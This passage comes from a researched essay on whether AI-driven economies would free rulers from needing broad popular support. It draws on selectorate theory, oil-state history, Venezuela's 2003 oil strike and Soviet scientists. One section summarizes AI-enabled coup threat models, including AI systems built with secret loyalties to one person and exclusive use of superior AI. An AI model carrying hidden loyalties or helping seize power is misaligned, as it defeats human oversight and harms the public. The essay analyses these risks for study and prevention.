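The wider statistical support for the theory is weak. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) re-estimated 70 results from the 2003 book that made the theory famous. Once they controlled properly for democracy, 28 of the results were no longer statistically significant and another 5 had reversed. The book reported that living under the largest kind of coalition adds nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times Clarke and Stone's estimate. The book built its measure of coalition size from standard democracy scores, then used a method that credited coalition size with everything the two measures had in common. The 2008 tests still use that measure of coalition size. People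 do live longer in democracies, but these data don't show that coalition size is the reason. The conclusion about 5,000 researchers therefore has to rest on the arithmetic of private payments, which is hard to dispute if money is what the researchers want.

### Does a ruler need a whole country to find 5,000 researchers?

Needing researchers may lead a ruler to benefit more of the population, partly because nobody knows at birth who will be a great researcher. A ruler who wants the best 5,000 may have to educate millions.

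Drago and Laine make a similar argument about industrial states in an essay from The Intelligence Curse. They draw on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming societies almost all became rigid hierarchies, and that industry then favored states with educated workers, wealthy consumers, and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. Competition pushed states to adopt these features. Drago and Laine also borrow an older example from a paper by MacInnes and co-authors. Bronze was so scarce that only a small, chariot-riding elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Power spread out again with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population.

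In these examples, the people who gained were numerous as well as useful. Industry needed millions of skilled workers, so states built schools for them. Research that needs 5,000 experts and very expensive data centres looks more like bronze weapons, which few people could afford.

A ruler who needs AI researchers has a good reason to provide primary school for every child, but a much weaker reason to educate all but the most talented to the age of eighteen. Suppose a country of 300 million has four million children in each school year, and one child in 10,000 could become a leading AI researcher. That makes 400 a year, twice as many as the ruler would need to maintain a workforce of 5,000 researchers with 25-year careers. Twelve years of school for every child, at $10,000 a year each, would cost $480 billion a year. It would cost only about $176 billion to teach all children for four years,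 test them, and give the best 1% eight more years of excellent schooling at $50,000 a year each. Tests at that age would miss many late developers, so the ruler might well pay for a few more years of school for everyone.

Even the cheaper plan takes twenty years to produce a researcher. A ruler who expects AI to do the research by then has little reason to start training one, and could meanwhile recruit researchers from countries that have already paid for their schooling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop investing in human skills before AI has replaced them.

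Economic usefulness may also explain less of the history than Drago and Laine suggest. Carvalho argues that fear of socialist revolution led advanced economies to build their welfare states. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* combines the two explanations: industry brought large numbers of workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes and protests, while states came to rely on ordinary people's taxes and willingness to fight. The essay acknowledges that there is no single accepted theory of which of these caused democracy.

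Being indispensable was not enough by itself to restrain a ruler. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives the example of medieval peasants, who grew all the food but were too poor, illiterate and dispersed to use this as leverage. AI researchers can organise quickly because there are only a few thousand of them, in a handful of offices. This makes it easier for them to bargain, but it also means they don't need the public's help, whereas factory workers needed many allies to hold a national strike.

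South Korea and Taiwan are perhaps the best cases for the optimistic view. Kulveit and colleagues say that their autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped substantially to turn them into democracies two generations later. When asked about such countries in the Growth Lab talk, the selectorate theorists said that a ruler who sees an uprising coming may do better to broaden the coalition than to crush the revolt, and that their theory predicts which rulers will do so. On either account, it took a large educated population to change the government, and a few excellent laboratories would not have had the same effect.

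### Could researchers leave?

Being able to emigrate gives researchers bargaining power even if they don't organise. In the same talk, Bueno de Mesquita notes that countries with large coalitions attract many immigrants and lose few people, because they are better places to live. A ruler of a less pleasant country would have to compete with them for researchers. Losing a researcher to a rival company is also worse than having one quit, because it improves the rival's technology as well as slowing the ruler's own progress.

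Paying researchers to put up with the regime would often be cheaper for the ruler than competing for them by making the whole country freer. If each of the 5,000 researchers would accept an extra $1 million a year to live there, the total would be $5 billion, or 5% of an income of $100 billion. The ruler could not pay 50 million skilled workers the same premium, and even $1,000 each would take half the income. The ruler could also build an enclave with open internet access, foreign schools and its own courts. With the researchers' families, and the doctors and teachers those families would want, the enclave might hold 100,000 people, still a very small part of a country of 300 million.

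A ruler could instead forbid researchers to leave, as the Soviet Union did. Watching 5,000 people is easier than watching millions. Getting good ideas from them is harder than watching them, because an official can't easily tell a researcher who has no ideas from one who is withholding them. Some researchers might also refuse any sum to live where their neighbours have no rights. If enough of them refused, the ruler would have to extend freedoms to everyone. Whether that happens depends more on the researchers' principles than on how much the ruler needs them.

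### Does research need an open society?

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), argue that dictatorships have trouble innovating for long. They call institutions extractive when a small group uses them to take wealth from everybody else. A country with such institutions can grow for a time by moving workers and capital into more productive industries. Eventually it needs new ideas, but people have little reason to invent things if the powerful can take the profits, and the powerful may block inventions that threaten their position. In one of the book's examples, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for a knitting machine in 1589, saying that it would put her subjects out of work.

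Both problems become smaller when the innovators are few and work for the ruler. A ruler can secure profits for 5,000 people simply by continuing to pay them, and a ruler who owns the AI company also gains from its inventions. In an earlier paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that rulers block new technology mainly when they face some competition and could lose power through the change. Firmly entrenched rulers have little reason to block it, and foreign threats reduce the incentive further. A secure dictator in a race with other countries might therefore sponsor AI research enthusiastically.

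Their argument works better for innovations that come from outsiders. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but a young company, OpenAI, made the first hugely popular product with it. A ruler who permitted only one AI company might never have seen that product. Even a country that needs few researchers may have to let many people try, because nobody can tell beforehand who will succeed. This gives a ruler a reason to permit new companies and the publication of research, but not to hold elections.

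Well-informed people can also restrain a ruler through what they can tell the public. In *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman model a dictator who stays in power because the public believes the government is competent. Citizens judge this from their living standards, from propaganda and from what an elite that knows the truth tells them through independent media. The dictator can either pay the elite to keep quiet or censor it, but both cost money, and raising the money lowers the living standards by which the public judges the government.

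Buying the silence of educated people is very expensive if the economy needs millions of them. A ruler who needs only thousands could easily afford it, and the 5,000 researchers in the example already receive $2 million each. They might still endanger the ruler by revealing what the AI systems can do and what the government uses them for, but a few people who live in one place are easy to censor. In Guriev and Treisman's model, a large informed public restrains the ruler, and an economy built around a small research staff would no longer require such a public.

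### When AI does the research

Researchers could quickly lose their position if AI learned to do their work. Carvalho mentions the samurai, who were among the world's most skilled swordsmen but were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The samurai lost their place in Japanese society with this change.

Researchers would probably foresee a ruler needing fewer of them, and selectorate theory describes how supporters react to that prospect. Those who remain in a smaller coalition get larger shares, but nobody can be sure of remaining, and the loss from being dropped is greater than the gain from a larger share. Supporters therefore tend to oppose a purge and may desert a ruler who seems to be planning one. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, rulers have to present a purge as an accomplished fact. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who called Iraq's leading officials to a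 meeting six days after taking the presidency in 1979 and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters. Guards led them out one by one, and the officials who remained cheered.

Researchers do much of the work of automating their own jobs, which resembles a purge carried out partly by the people it will remove. This suggests they should resist, or at least demand a great deal of money in advance. They might fail to act together if each hoped to be among the last replaced, or expected shares in the company to be worth more than a career.

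A ruler without human researchers would still need other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what happens if AI replaces them too. Seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and coups have failed because soldiers or officials refused to take part. The report describes three ways AI could remove the need for this cooperation. A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

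Automated research matters most for the secret loyalties. A company head would need engineers to plant one today, and any of them could refuse or tell the press. If AI systems did the engineering, the plot might need only a few people. Human researchers provide a check unrelated to their pay, because they can see what the company is building. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that even dictators rely on a coalition to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that its members can abandon a leader who displeases them. Automated armies and bureaucracies would not be able to do this.

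Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar loss of influence even if nobody plots it. They share Drago and Laine's worry about tax revenue, and they describe two other ways governments depend on people that AI could end. Citizens staff the police and the army, so a government cannot do too much harm to the families its soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. People also write, interpret and apply the law, which leaves room for judgment and mercy.

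Each replacement would look sensible at the time. A government could save money by automating its offices and keep up with its enemies by automating its army. AI officials, if they stay under control, don't take bribes or build their own followings. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the remaining human institutions would rescue each other. If AI took most jobs, for instance, voters might demand that the state support them. They would then depend on payments from a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

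### Whom a ruler would still need

Most of these arguments require AI to do far more than AI research. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* identifies the automation of labour in general as the main driver of concentrated power, ahead of a runaway lead in AI development. Even after an AI company dismisses its last researcher, the ruler would still rely on human soldiers, tax collectors, judges and power station workers. Drago and Laine expect the limits of robotics to delay the transformation of the physical world, so this reliance could last for years.

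These groups differ in how quickly they could hurt a ruler. If electricity workers walked out, data centres could lose power within hours or days. Chip makers would take longer to have an effect, because existing data centres keep working when chip deliveries stop. But they could prevent the ruler from adding compute, which is one of the main ways of keeping a lead once AI does the research (see the previous section).

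*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between people and increasingly capable AI systems. In the model, a small elite that controls the AI's computing and supply chain stays better off than it was before AI until the systems are almost independent, even if the systems don't care about the elite's interests. The rest of the population can become worse off than before AI much sooner. The model is about leverage over AI, and a ruler might respond differently, but in both cases the last people with leverage are a small group.

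Many of those people would also be foreigners. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines made in the Netherlands. A ruler anywhere else would have to stay on good terms with the Taiwanese and Dutch governments. Those governments could ask for better treatment of the ruler's citizens in return for chips, but they might equally ask for money or military support.

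Suppose the ruler needs half a million people to build and power data centres, and another two million soldiers and officials. These 2.5 million people would outnumber the researchers 500 to 1 and represent a much broader part of society. In the first table, though, 2.5 million supporters were still far too few to make water and courts a better use of $10 billion than cash, which would give each supporter a $4,000 bonus. The main protection for other citizens might be family ties, since 2.5 million people have many parents, siblings and friends, and would be reluctant to fire on them. Kulveit and colleagues' point about the security forces depends on these ties, which AI soldiers would not have.

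### Votes and courts

People who produce little can still have political power. If votes counted only when voters were useful to the treasury, governments would have cut pensions long ago. One in five people in the European Union is now 65 or over, and Vlandas argues in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* that their votes push governments towards pensions and low inflation at the expense of other aims. According to The Political Quarterly, the prospect of a property wealth tax to pay for social care helped cost Theresa May a parliamentary majority in 2017, though its coverage also expresses doubt that retired people all want the same economic policies.

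This is good evidence that elections can protect people who don't work, but weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody works. Retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and human officials count the votes and human police would enforce a court ruling. A court has no army, so its judgment against a ruler matters only if soldiers, officials and others refuse to help the ruler ignore it.

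Formal rights can also last longer than the power behind them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out in an interview with Wilbin that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Both groups remained comfortable, however, and a powerless public treated as well as the British royal family would have few material complaints.

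Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment leaves out conflict. In that account, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects people to organise and demand new laws in response to what they think is coming, well before AI can do everything. The timing favours such a reaction if AI takes over research first, because the public would then have a clear warning for some years while the ruler still needed human soldiers and electricity workers, who could refuse to cooperate. This period might be short if robots and automated weapons arrived soon afterwards.

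## Historical and statistical studies of how much innovation oil needs

The comparison with AI depends on oil being able to fund a government for decades without new ideas. Oil fields run down, and their owners spend heavily to replace the lost output. This spending weakens the comparison only if it goes towards new ideas. Drilling a second well of the same design as the first takes money and labour but no new ideas.

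### How fast oil fields run down

In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 mostly rich countries on energy, published *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates*. IEA analysts used production records from about 15,000 oil and gas fields to calculate how fast output had fallen since each field's peak. The next table gives some of the averages for conventional oil, which flows fairly easily through the surrounding rock.

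| Conventional oil fields | Average fall in output per year since the peak |
|---|---|
| Middle East | 1.8% |
| Supergiant fields (over 5 billion barrels) | 2.7% |
| World | 5.6% |
| Europe | 9.7% |
| Small fields (under 100 million barrels) | 11.6% |

The 5.6% average includes the effect of owners' continued investment in these fields. Owners rarely stop investing in a field that still makes money, so the analysts had to estimate the decline without investment. They estimated how much extra oil the investment had produced and subtracted it, which raised the world average to about 8.5% a year. Even for this higher figure, they assumed that workers would keep running and repairing the equipment.

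If every owner stopped investing at the end of 2025, world oil output would fall by about 8% a year over the next decade, the same rate as in the earlier example. The Middle East and Russia would lose about 45% of their oil and gas output in ten years, or 6% a year, while the United States would lose 75% over the same period.

Companies have spent about $550 billion a year since 2019 on finding and developing oil and gas, and the IEA estimates that 90% of this only made up for decline at existing fields. Roughly three quarters of the investment goes into oil, so keeping oil output level costs about $375 billion a year. That is about 15% of the world's oil sales, which come to about $2.5 trillion a year at $70 a barrel. An oil state has to reinvest, but it can live on the income left after reinvestment and running costs.

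### Known methods and new ideas

Most of the investment pays for familiar work. About 40% goes into existing conventional fields, where companies drill extra wells between the old ones, install pumps, or inject water to push out more oil. Another 20–30% goes into new conventional fields, 20–25% into American shale, and about 10% into exploration. Exploration produces new information, but geologists can do it with standard equipment.

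Enhanced recovery, in which companies inject steam, chemicals or carbon dioxide to loosen the remaining oil, involves more innovation. At the Weyburn field in Canada, carbon dioxide helped raise output from 18,000 barrels a day in 2000 to 30,000 in 2006. But companies produce only about 3% of the world's oil this way.

Oil companies also spend little of their revenue on research. ExxonMobil has recently spent around $1 billion a year on research and development, about 0.3% of its revenue. This understates how much research the industry relies on, because specialist firms such as SLB (formerly Schlumberger) develop much of the technology and sell it to any oil company.

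The IEA's projections give some idea of how long oil income could last without discoveries. The world produced 98 million barrels of oil a day in 2024.

| What companies do after 2025 | Million barrels a day in 2035 | Million barrels a day in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop investing | 42 | 15 |
| Invest in existing fields, approved projects and shale | 82 | 51 |
| Also develop other oil they have already found | 95 | 79 |

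In the last row, output after 25 years is still about 80% of today's level, even though nobody has found another field. But the projections assume that shale drillers keep getting more efficient, so output would be somewhat lower without any new ideas.

New oil is becoming harder to find, just as new ideas are in many fields of research. Companies discover about 90% less oil and gas each year than in the 1960s, and the cost of finding a barrel rose by around 50% between 2015 and 2024. But this affects an oil state's income very slowly. New conventional projects have recently taken almost 20 years from exploration licence to first oil, so a ruler who ended all exploration tomorrow would lose almost no income before the 2040s.

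### Minerals as products of knowledge

Knowledge matters much more over a century. David and Wright (1997), in *Increasing Returns and the Genesis of American Resource Abundance*, argue that Americans exploited their mineral deposits much more fully than other countries did, and that the richness of those deposits alone does not explain why the United States became the world's leading mineral producer.

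As evidence, David and Wright compare the country's share of world mineral output in 1913 with its share of the minerals then in the ground. They estimate the second share by adding everything mined since 1913 to the reserves known in 1989. Wright and Czelusta (2004), in *Mineral Resources and Economic Development*, set out the same calculation for Latin America.

| Mineral | US share of 1913 output | US share in the ground | Latin American share of 1913 output | Latin American share in the ground |
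|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 65% | 20% | 7% | 22% |
| Copper | 56% | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| Zinc | 37% | 14% | 0.6% | 12% |
| Iron ore | 36% | 12% | 0.02% | 12% |
| Bauxite | 37% | 0.5% | 0% | 29% |

The two regions had about the same amount of oil, but the United States produced nearly nine times as much. David and Wright attribute the difference largely to organised searching. By 1860 nearly every American state had paid for a geological survey, and by 1890 more than 20 colleges were granting mining degrees, according to Stanford University News Service's *Economic historians ask*. As late as 1947, the British government had only 58 geologists across its empire.

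Searching also changed what people believed about geology. In a 1910 survey, geologists from around the world estimated that the United States had 70% of the iron ore that might still be found. The country's estimated share is now about 8%. The United States had seemed so rich in ore partly because people had searched it so thoroughly.

The calculation has weaknesses. Estimates of reserves in 1989 depended partly on where people had looked. In an earlier version, *The Origins of American Resource Abundance* (1996), David and Wright also report that Europe's output in 1913 exceeded its geological share by even more than America's did. The countries that industrialised first may simply have mined their minerals first. Even so, geology alone cannot explain gaps this large.

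These ideas did not require many people. A few dozen experts and good public maps could greatly increase a country's known oil. Wright and Czelusta report that at least forty professional geologists worked in California between 1900 and 1911, probably more than in any other oil region in the world. Geologists there helped popularise the theory that oil collects beneath arches in layers of rock. A rich discovery at Cushing, Oklahoma, in 1911 supported the theory, and for the next 15 years companies made most of their new finds by mapping such arches at the surface.

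Changes in law have had similar effects. Australia banned iron ore exports in 1938 because officials feared the country would run out. It lifted the ban in the 1960s and encouraged exploration, and by 1967 its proven reserves of high-grade ore were more than 40 times what they had been ten years earlier. Peru began privatising its mines in 1992, and its mining exports had doubled to $3 billion by 1999.

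Statistical studies suggest that these were not isolated cases. *Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration* (2020), by James Cust and Torfinn Harding, compares drilling on the two sides of national borders, where the geology is likely to be similar. Companies chose the side with better institutions about two times out of three. *The Shifting Natural Wealth of Nations* (2019), by Rabah Arezki, Frederick van der Ploeg and Frederik Toscani, estimates that major discoveries in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa would have increased only a quarter as much since the early 1990s if those economies had stayed closed.

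A country's known oil therefore depends partly on how it treats those who look for it. But they are often foreign companies, which mainly want secure contracts and permission to take their profits home. A dictator can offer both without giving citizens any new rights.

### How drillers turned shale into a resource

Shale is a dense rock through which oil and gas hardly flow. Geologists had long known that the Barnett Shale in Texas held gas, but nobody could extract it profitably. George Mitchell's company, Mitchell Energy, started drilling there in 1981 and kept trying for about seventeen years, with help from government research and tax credits. Its engineers pumped fluid into the rock at high pressure to crack it so gas could escape into the well. They used an expensive gel until the late 1990s, when engineer Nick Steinsberger tried a mixture that was mostly water. The new mixture cost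 much less and worked better.

Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 for about $3.5 billion and combined the method with wells that run sideways through the shale. Other companies then used the combination to extract oil. World shale gas output rose from 150 billion cubic metres in 2010 to 940 billion in 2024, nearly 90% of it in the United States, and American oil output almost tripled in 15 years. An invention had turned existing rock into a new resource.

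A typical shale well produces about 80% of the oil or gas it will ever yield in its first two years, compared with less than 10% for a conventional well. The IEA estimates that more than three quarters of the 10,000 shale oil wells started in the United States in 2025 only replaced output lost at older wells. If drilling stopped, shale oil output would fall by 35% in the first year and another 18% in the second.

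A shale company therefore has to renew its income constantly, but it can do so mostly by repeating what it already does. Once engineers know how to drill and crack a particular kind of rock, crews can do it again a few hundred metres away. The objection from innovation depends on a constant need for new ideas, which is a separate problem from fast decline.

Shale companies have continued to innovate, partly because a company that kept its old methods would have lost money at the lower oil prices that followed the 2014 crash. Before the crash, they needed a price above $90 a barrel to earn a reasonable return. In 2024, they needed about $50. Crews now drill three times as far in a day as they did in 2010. Some of the improvement made up for the loss of the best drilling sites. In this respect, shale is more like AI than a Saudi oil field is.

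### Hiring the skills from abroad

Most oil states did not have to educate their citizens before they could produce oil. In 1933 the king of Saudi Arabia gave Standard Oil of California the right to search for oil, and the company's geologists found large quantities in 1938. Its subsidiary, later called Aramco, brought its own engineers and paid the government for the oil. The government bought Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980. Many American staff stayed on, and the government could pay them out of oil income while Saudis trained to take over.

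Foreign expertise could keep oil flowing even during a war. Angola's Takula field started production in 1982, seven years into a civil war. The government called itself Marxist, but an American company ran the field, and Cuban soldiers helped protect the area. Output reached 120,000 barrels a day in 1987 and then began to fall. In the early 1990s the company injected water into the field, and output soon rose to 170,000. Angola's government benefited from decades of engineering knowledge without having to build universities or persuade its citizens to cooperate.

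Chile's copper industry also grew for decades with little local expertise. Wright and Czelusta quote the economist Patricio Meller's remark that in the 1950s foreign libraries held more information about Chilean copper than libraries in Chile did.

After companies found oil in Norway in 1969, its government bargained with foreign companies for skills as well as money, set up a state oil company, and trained engineers at Norwegian colleges. Norwegians became experts in deep-water platforms and sold them abroad. Wright and Czelusta use the case to show that an oil country can become a centre of innovation. But Norway already had a strong engineering tradition, and other oil states could choose not to train so many people.

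Relying on foreign companies also carries risks. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the British staff left and Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil. Output fell from about 240 million barrels in 1950 to 11 million in 1952, and the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow the government in 1953. The boycott probably did more damage than the loss of staff, because Iran could not sell much of the oil it could still produce. In this case, dependence on foreign companies gave power to foreign governments, and Iranian citizens did not benefit.

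An AI company's owner might find it harder to hire the necessary skills than a government with oil did. By the 1970s, a government could pay any of many firms to drill an oil well, but leading AI companies rarely sell their best research methods.

### The strike at Venezuela's state oil company

Venezuela's government lost many of its oil experts at once in 2003. The state oil company, PDVSA, had a highly skilled staff. Wright and Czelusta describe how it developed ways to use the unusually heavy oil of the Orinoco Belt, including a new fuel for power stations. PDVSA's managers also had a history of resisting politicians, and in the 1980s they invested the company's money abroad to keep it from the government.

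Hugo Chávez, elected president in 1998, wanted more control over the company and its income. In April 2002 he dismissed several executives on live television. Huge protests followed, and a coup removed him for two days. After he returned, he gave the executives their jobs back, but the dispute continued.

On 2 December 2002, the main business and trade union federations began a general strike to force Chávez to resign or hold early elections. Many of PDVSA's managers and engineers joined, as did its tanker crews. Oil output fell from about 3 million barrels a day in November to well under a million in January. Venezuela had to import petrol, and its economy was about a quarter smaller in early 2003 than a year before.

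Chávez refused to resign. The government dismissed about 18,000 people, nearly half of PDVSA's staff, including many of the researchers at its laboratory. Soldiers took over tankers and installations, while loyal workers, retirees and contractors restarted production. The strike collapsed after about two months. By independent estimates, output recovered to roughly 2.5 million barrels a day later that year, though the government claimed more than 3 million.

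In 2004 Chávez won a vote on whether to remove him. He was re-elected in 2006 and stayed in office until his death in 2013. He was lucky that the oil price rose from around $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $60 in 2006. At those prices, PDVSA's daily oil revenue would have doubled from $75 million in 2002 to $150 million in 2006, even though it sold 2.5 million barrels a day rather than 3 million. Chávez spent much of the money on popular health and food programmes.

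Dismissing the experts still cost Venezuela sales, about $11 billion in 2006 if it accounted for the whole shortfall of half a million barrels a day. Output later fell much further, to around 500,000 barrels a day in 2020. By then PDVSA had neglected its fields for years, oil prices had crashed, and the United States had imposed sanctions, so nobody can say how much of the collapse the dismissals caused. A ruler who expects to be in power for only ten years may care little about damage that takes fifteen years to appear.

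Iranian oil workers were more successful in 1978. Their strikes cut output from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million, and the shah left the country in January 1979. But millions of other Iranians were also protesting or on strike, and the army was losing the will to stop them. Chávez, by contrast, had removed disloyal officers after the coup, kept the army's support, and still had millions of voters on his side. In both countries, the strikers could cut off the ruler's money, but the outcome depended on the soldiers and the public.

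A strike at an AI company might do more lasting damage. Most of the oil that PDVSA failed to pump in January 2003 was still underground in June, although some older wells never fully recovered. An AI company that stopped improving its models for the same few months could lose its customers to a competitor. Its researchers might therefore have a stronger threat than PDVSA's engineers did, if competitors kept working and the company could not replace its researchers.

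### Does oil harm democracy?

The political comparison between AI and oil also assumes that oil makes governments less accountable. Hundreds of studies since 2001 have examined this claim, according to *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015).

Ross's 2001 study used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It compared countries' reliance on oil exports with their democracy scores five years later, accounting for earlier democracy scores, income, religion and OECD membership. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic.

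Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark is difficult because they differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead compared each country with itself as its dependence on oil and minerals changed. If Saudi Arabia was already undemocratic before it had oil, this method does not attribute that to oil. Their data went back to 1800, so they could observe many countries before those countries produced oil or minerals. They found no sign that growing dependence on these resources made countries less democratic.

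Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data by period. They accept that there may have been no resource curse before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980, when oil wealth began to make transitions to democracy less likely. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries gaining control of their oil industries during the 1970s and collecting rent that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

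This explanation fits the theory of the rentier state well, since a ruler can't buy support with money that goes to shareholders in London or New York. But Andersen and Ross chose their dividing line after the earlier results were known, and many other things changed around 1980. Dictatorships fell across Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Asia in the following years, while the Persian Gulf monarchies survived. Oil may have protected them, or they may have survived because of the region's history and alliances.

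The measure of oil wealth can also affect the result. Measures of dependence, such as oil's share of exports, can make oil look more harmful than it is, because a badly governed country may have few other industries and so export mostly oil even if it has little. Wright and Czelusta point out that Singapore, which has no oil fields, has one of the world's highest ratios of resource exports to national income. Measures of the quantity of oil can have the opposite effect, because a well-governed country may attract more exploration and so find more oil.

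Oil has probably helped existing autocracies survive since the 1970s, but there is little evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. These studies don't test whether the harm comes from oil's low need for new ideas. They measure oil income or exports, and oil differs from other sources of income in several ways.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the political danger would be greater for a government that owned its country's AI companies or could tax them heavily than for one whose country depended on foreign AI companies that paid it little tax. The second government would be in roughly the position of an oil state before the 1970s.

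### Differences of degree and of kind

Oil income also needs upkeep. Output falls by about 2% a year in old Middle Eastern fields, and shale output falls by more than a third in the first year if drilling stops. If AI income faded quickly without upkeep, it would differ from oil income in this respect only by degree. Oil also needed inventions to become so valuable, though it now needs far fewer of them for each dollar it earns.

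Oil and AI also differ in how lost income can be replaced, and this is closer to a difference in kind. An oil producer can replace it by drilling a new well, because the new oil sells for the same price as identical oil from the old well, even if a rival has invented a better drill. An AI company that has lost customers to a rival's better model would not win them back with another copy of last year's model. This difference lasts only as long as rivals keep improving their models.

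Natural resources can also lose their value to someone else's invention. In the decades before the First World War, Chile's government drew about half its revenue from taxes on exports of nitrate, a mineral used in fertiliser and explosives. German chemists then learned to make nitrogen compounds from air, and Chile's nitrate industry collapsed in the following decades. No comparable substitute for oil has emerged in more than a century, whereas AI companies release a better model every few months.

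## Historical cases of authoritarian states that needed scientists

Oil states could usually hire foreigners to do what their own people could not. A dictatorship that wanted an atomic bomb had to find most of its experts at home, because most of the foreigners who knew how to build one worked for its rivals. A ruler in a race to develop AI might have to do the same.

### Soviet prison laboratories

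Stalin's government needed scientists and engineers but did not trust them. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* describes how the secret police targeted intellectuals as "bourgeois specialists" who might have secret political views. From about 1930, the police put some of them to work in prison laboratories, or sharashki, many of which were inside the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. The prisoners lived much better than those in ordinary camps, and they knew the police could send them back there.

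Some Soviet prison laboratories did good work. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2, a successful wartime bomber, while he was a prisoner from 1937 to 1941. The rocket engineer Sergei Korolev nearly died at a gold mine in the far north-east before the police moved him to Tupolev's laboratory. He remained a prisoner until 1944, and in 1957 his team launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

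Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to work. Otherwise, it can be a reason to imprison them. The historian Asif Siddiqi found that the secret police sometimes arrested people because their professions were useful to the Gulag, including geologists whom they wanted for its mines, as David-Fox (2016) recounts in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*. Officials believed that forced labour cost little or nothing, which David-Fox calls an illusory trap.

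Forced research is easiest when an official can check the result, such as whether a bomber flies. The atomic bomb was also a fairly clear task, because the Americans had already shown that it was possible and Soviet spies had obtained much of the design. According to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the first Soviet reactor and bomb were almost exact copies of American ones, and forced labour helps explain how quickly they were built. But most of the leading physicists on the project were not prisoners. The government closed the prison laboratories after Stalin's death in 1953, and Korolev was a free and highly privileged employee when he built the rocket that carried Sputnik.

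### Cars, country houses and closed cities

In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, that the state could surely let several thousand people live very well, and several thousand more live even better, with their own cars and country houses. That year the government sharply raised scientists' pay, and a famine began that killed at least a million people. Selectorate theory predicts roughly this behaviour from a ruler who depends on a few thousand experts.

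The designers of the Soviet atomic bomb worked in Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, a city that did not appear on Soviet maps. Its shops had more food than those elsewhere, but residents needed permission to leave and could not tell their relatives where they lived. The Soviet Union eventually had ten closed nuclear cities with roughly 700,000 residents, about 0.25% of its population. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, was so valuable that the government would not let him fly and gave him a private railway carriage.

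The government could also fund a scientist generously while refusing to let him leave the country. Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited the Soviet Union in 1934 and officials stopped him from returning. They bought his laboratory equipment from Cambridge for £30,000 and built him an institute in Moscow. When the police arrested the physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Soviet leaders that he needed Landau to explain his latest experiments, and they released Landau a year later. Few other prisoners had such useful skills or a friend with that much influence.

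### Why Stalin spared physics but not genetics

In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who denied that genes existed, won Stalin's support for a ban on genetics. Officials dismissed thousands of biologists during Lysenko's rise, and the country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had died in prison in 1943. Officials planned a conference for 1949 to denounce relativity and quantum mechanics as contrary to Marxism, but cancelled it. The historian David Holloway recounts a story that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, had warned the head of the secret police that the bomb could not be built without these theories. Stalin supposedly agreed to leave the physicists in peace, saying he could always shoot them later.

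The story may not be exactly true, but Soviet physicists did keep using both theories. The concession covered little beyond what their work required, and it depended on what Stalin believed he needed. Soviet farms would have benefited from good genetics, but Lysenko promised quick harvests, and the damage he did was harder to see than a failed bomb test would have been.

Some biologists did benefit from the state's protection of physics. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky ran a department at a nuclear prison laboratory in the Urals, where he could study the effects of radiation on living things. Physicists also campaigned against Lysenko in the 1950s and 1960s. Even with their support, geneticists waited sixteen years to regain their freedom, because Lysenko lost his power only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported him, fell in October 1964.

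### Andrei Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov, who did as much as anyone to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, joined the Academy of Sciences at 32 and received the country's highest civilian honour three times. He also tried to use his position to protect the public from nuclear tests, having calculated that their fallout would eventually kill about 10,000 people for every megaton exploded. In 1961 he objected to a new series of tests, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. In 1962 he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another.

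Sakharov had more success with the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. He had urged his minister to propose a ban that still allowed underground tests. This may have helped, though Khrushchev had other reasons to want an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis.

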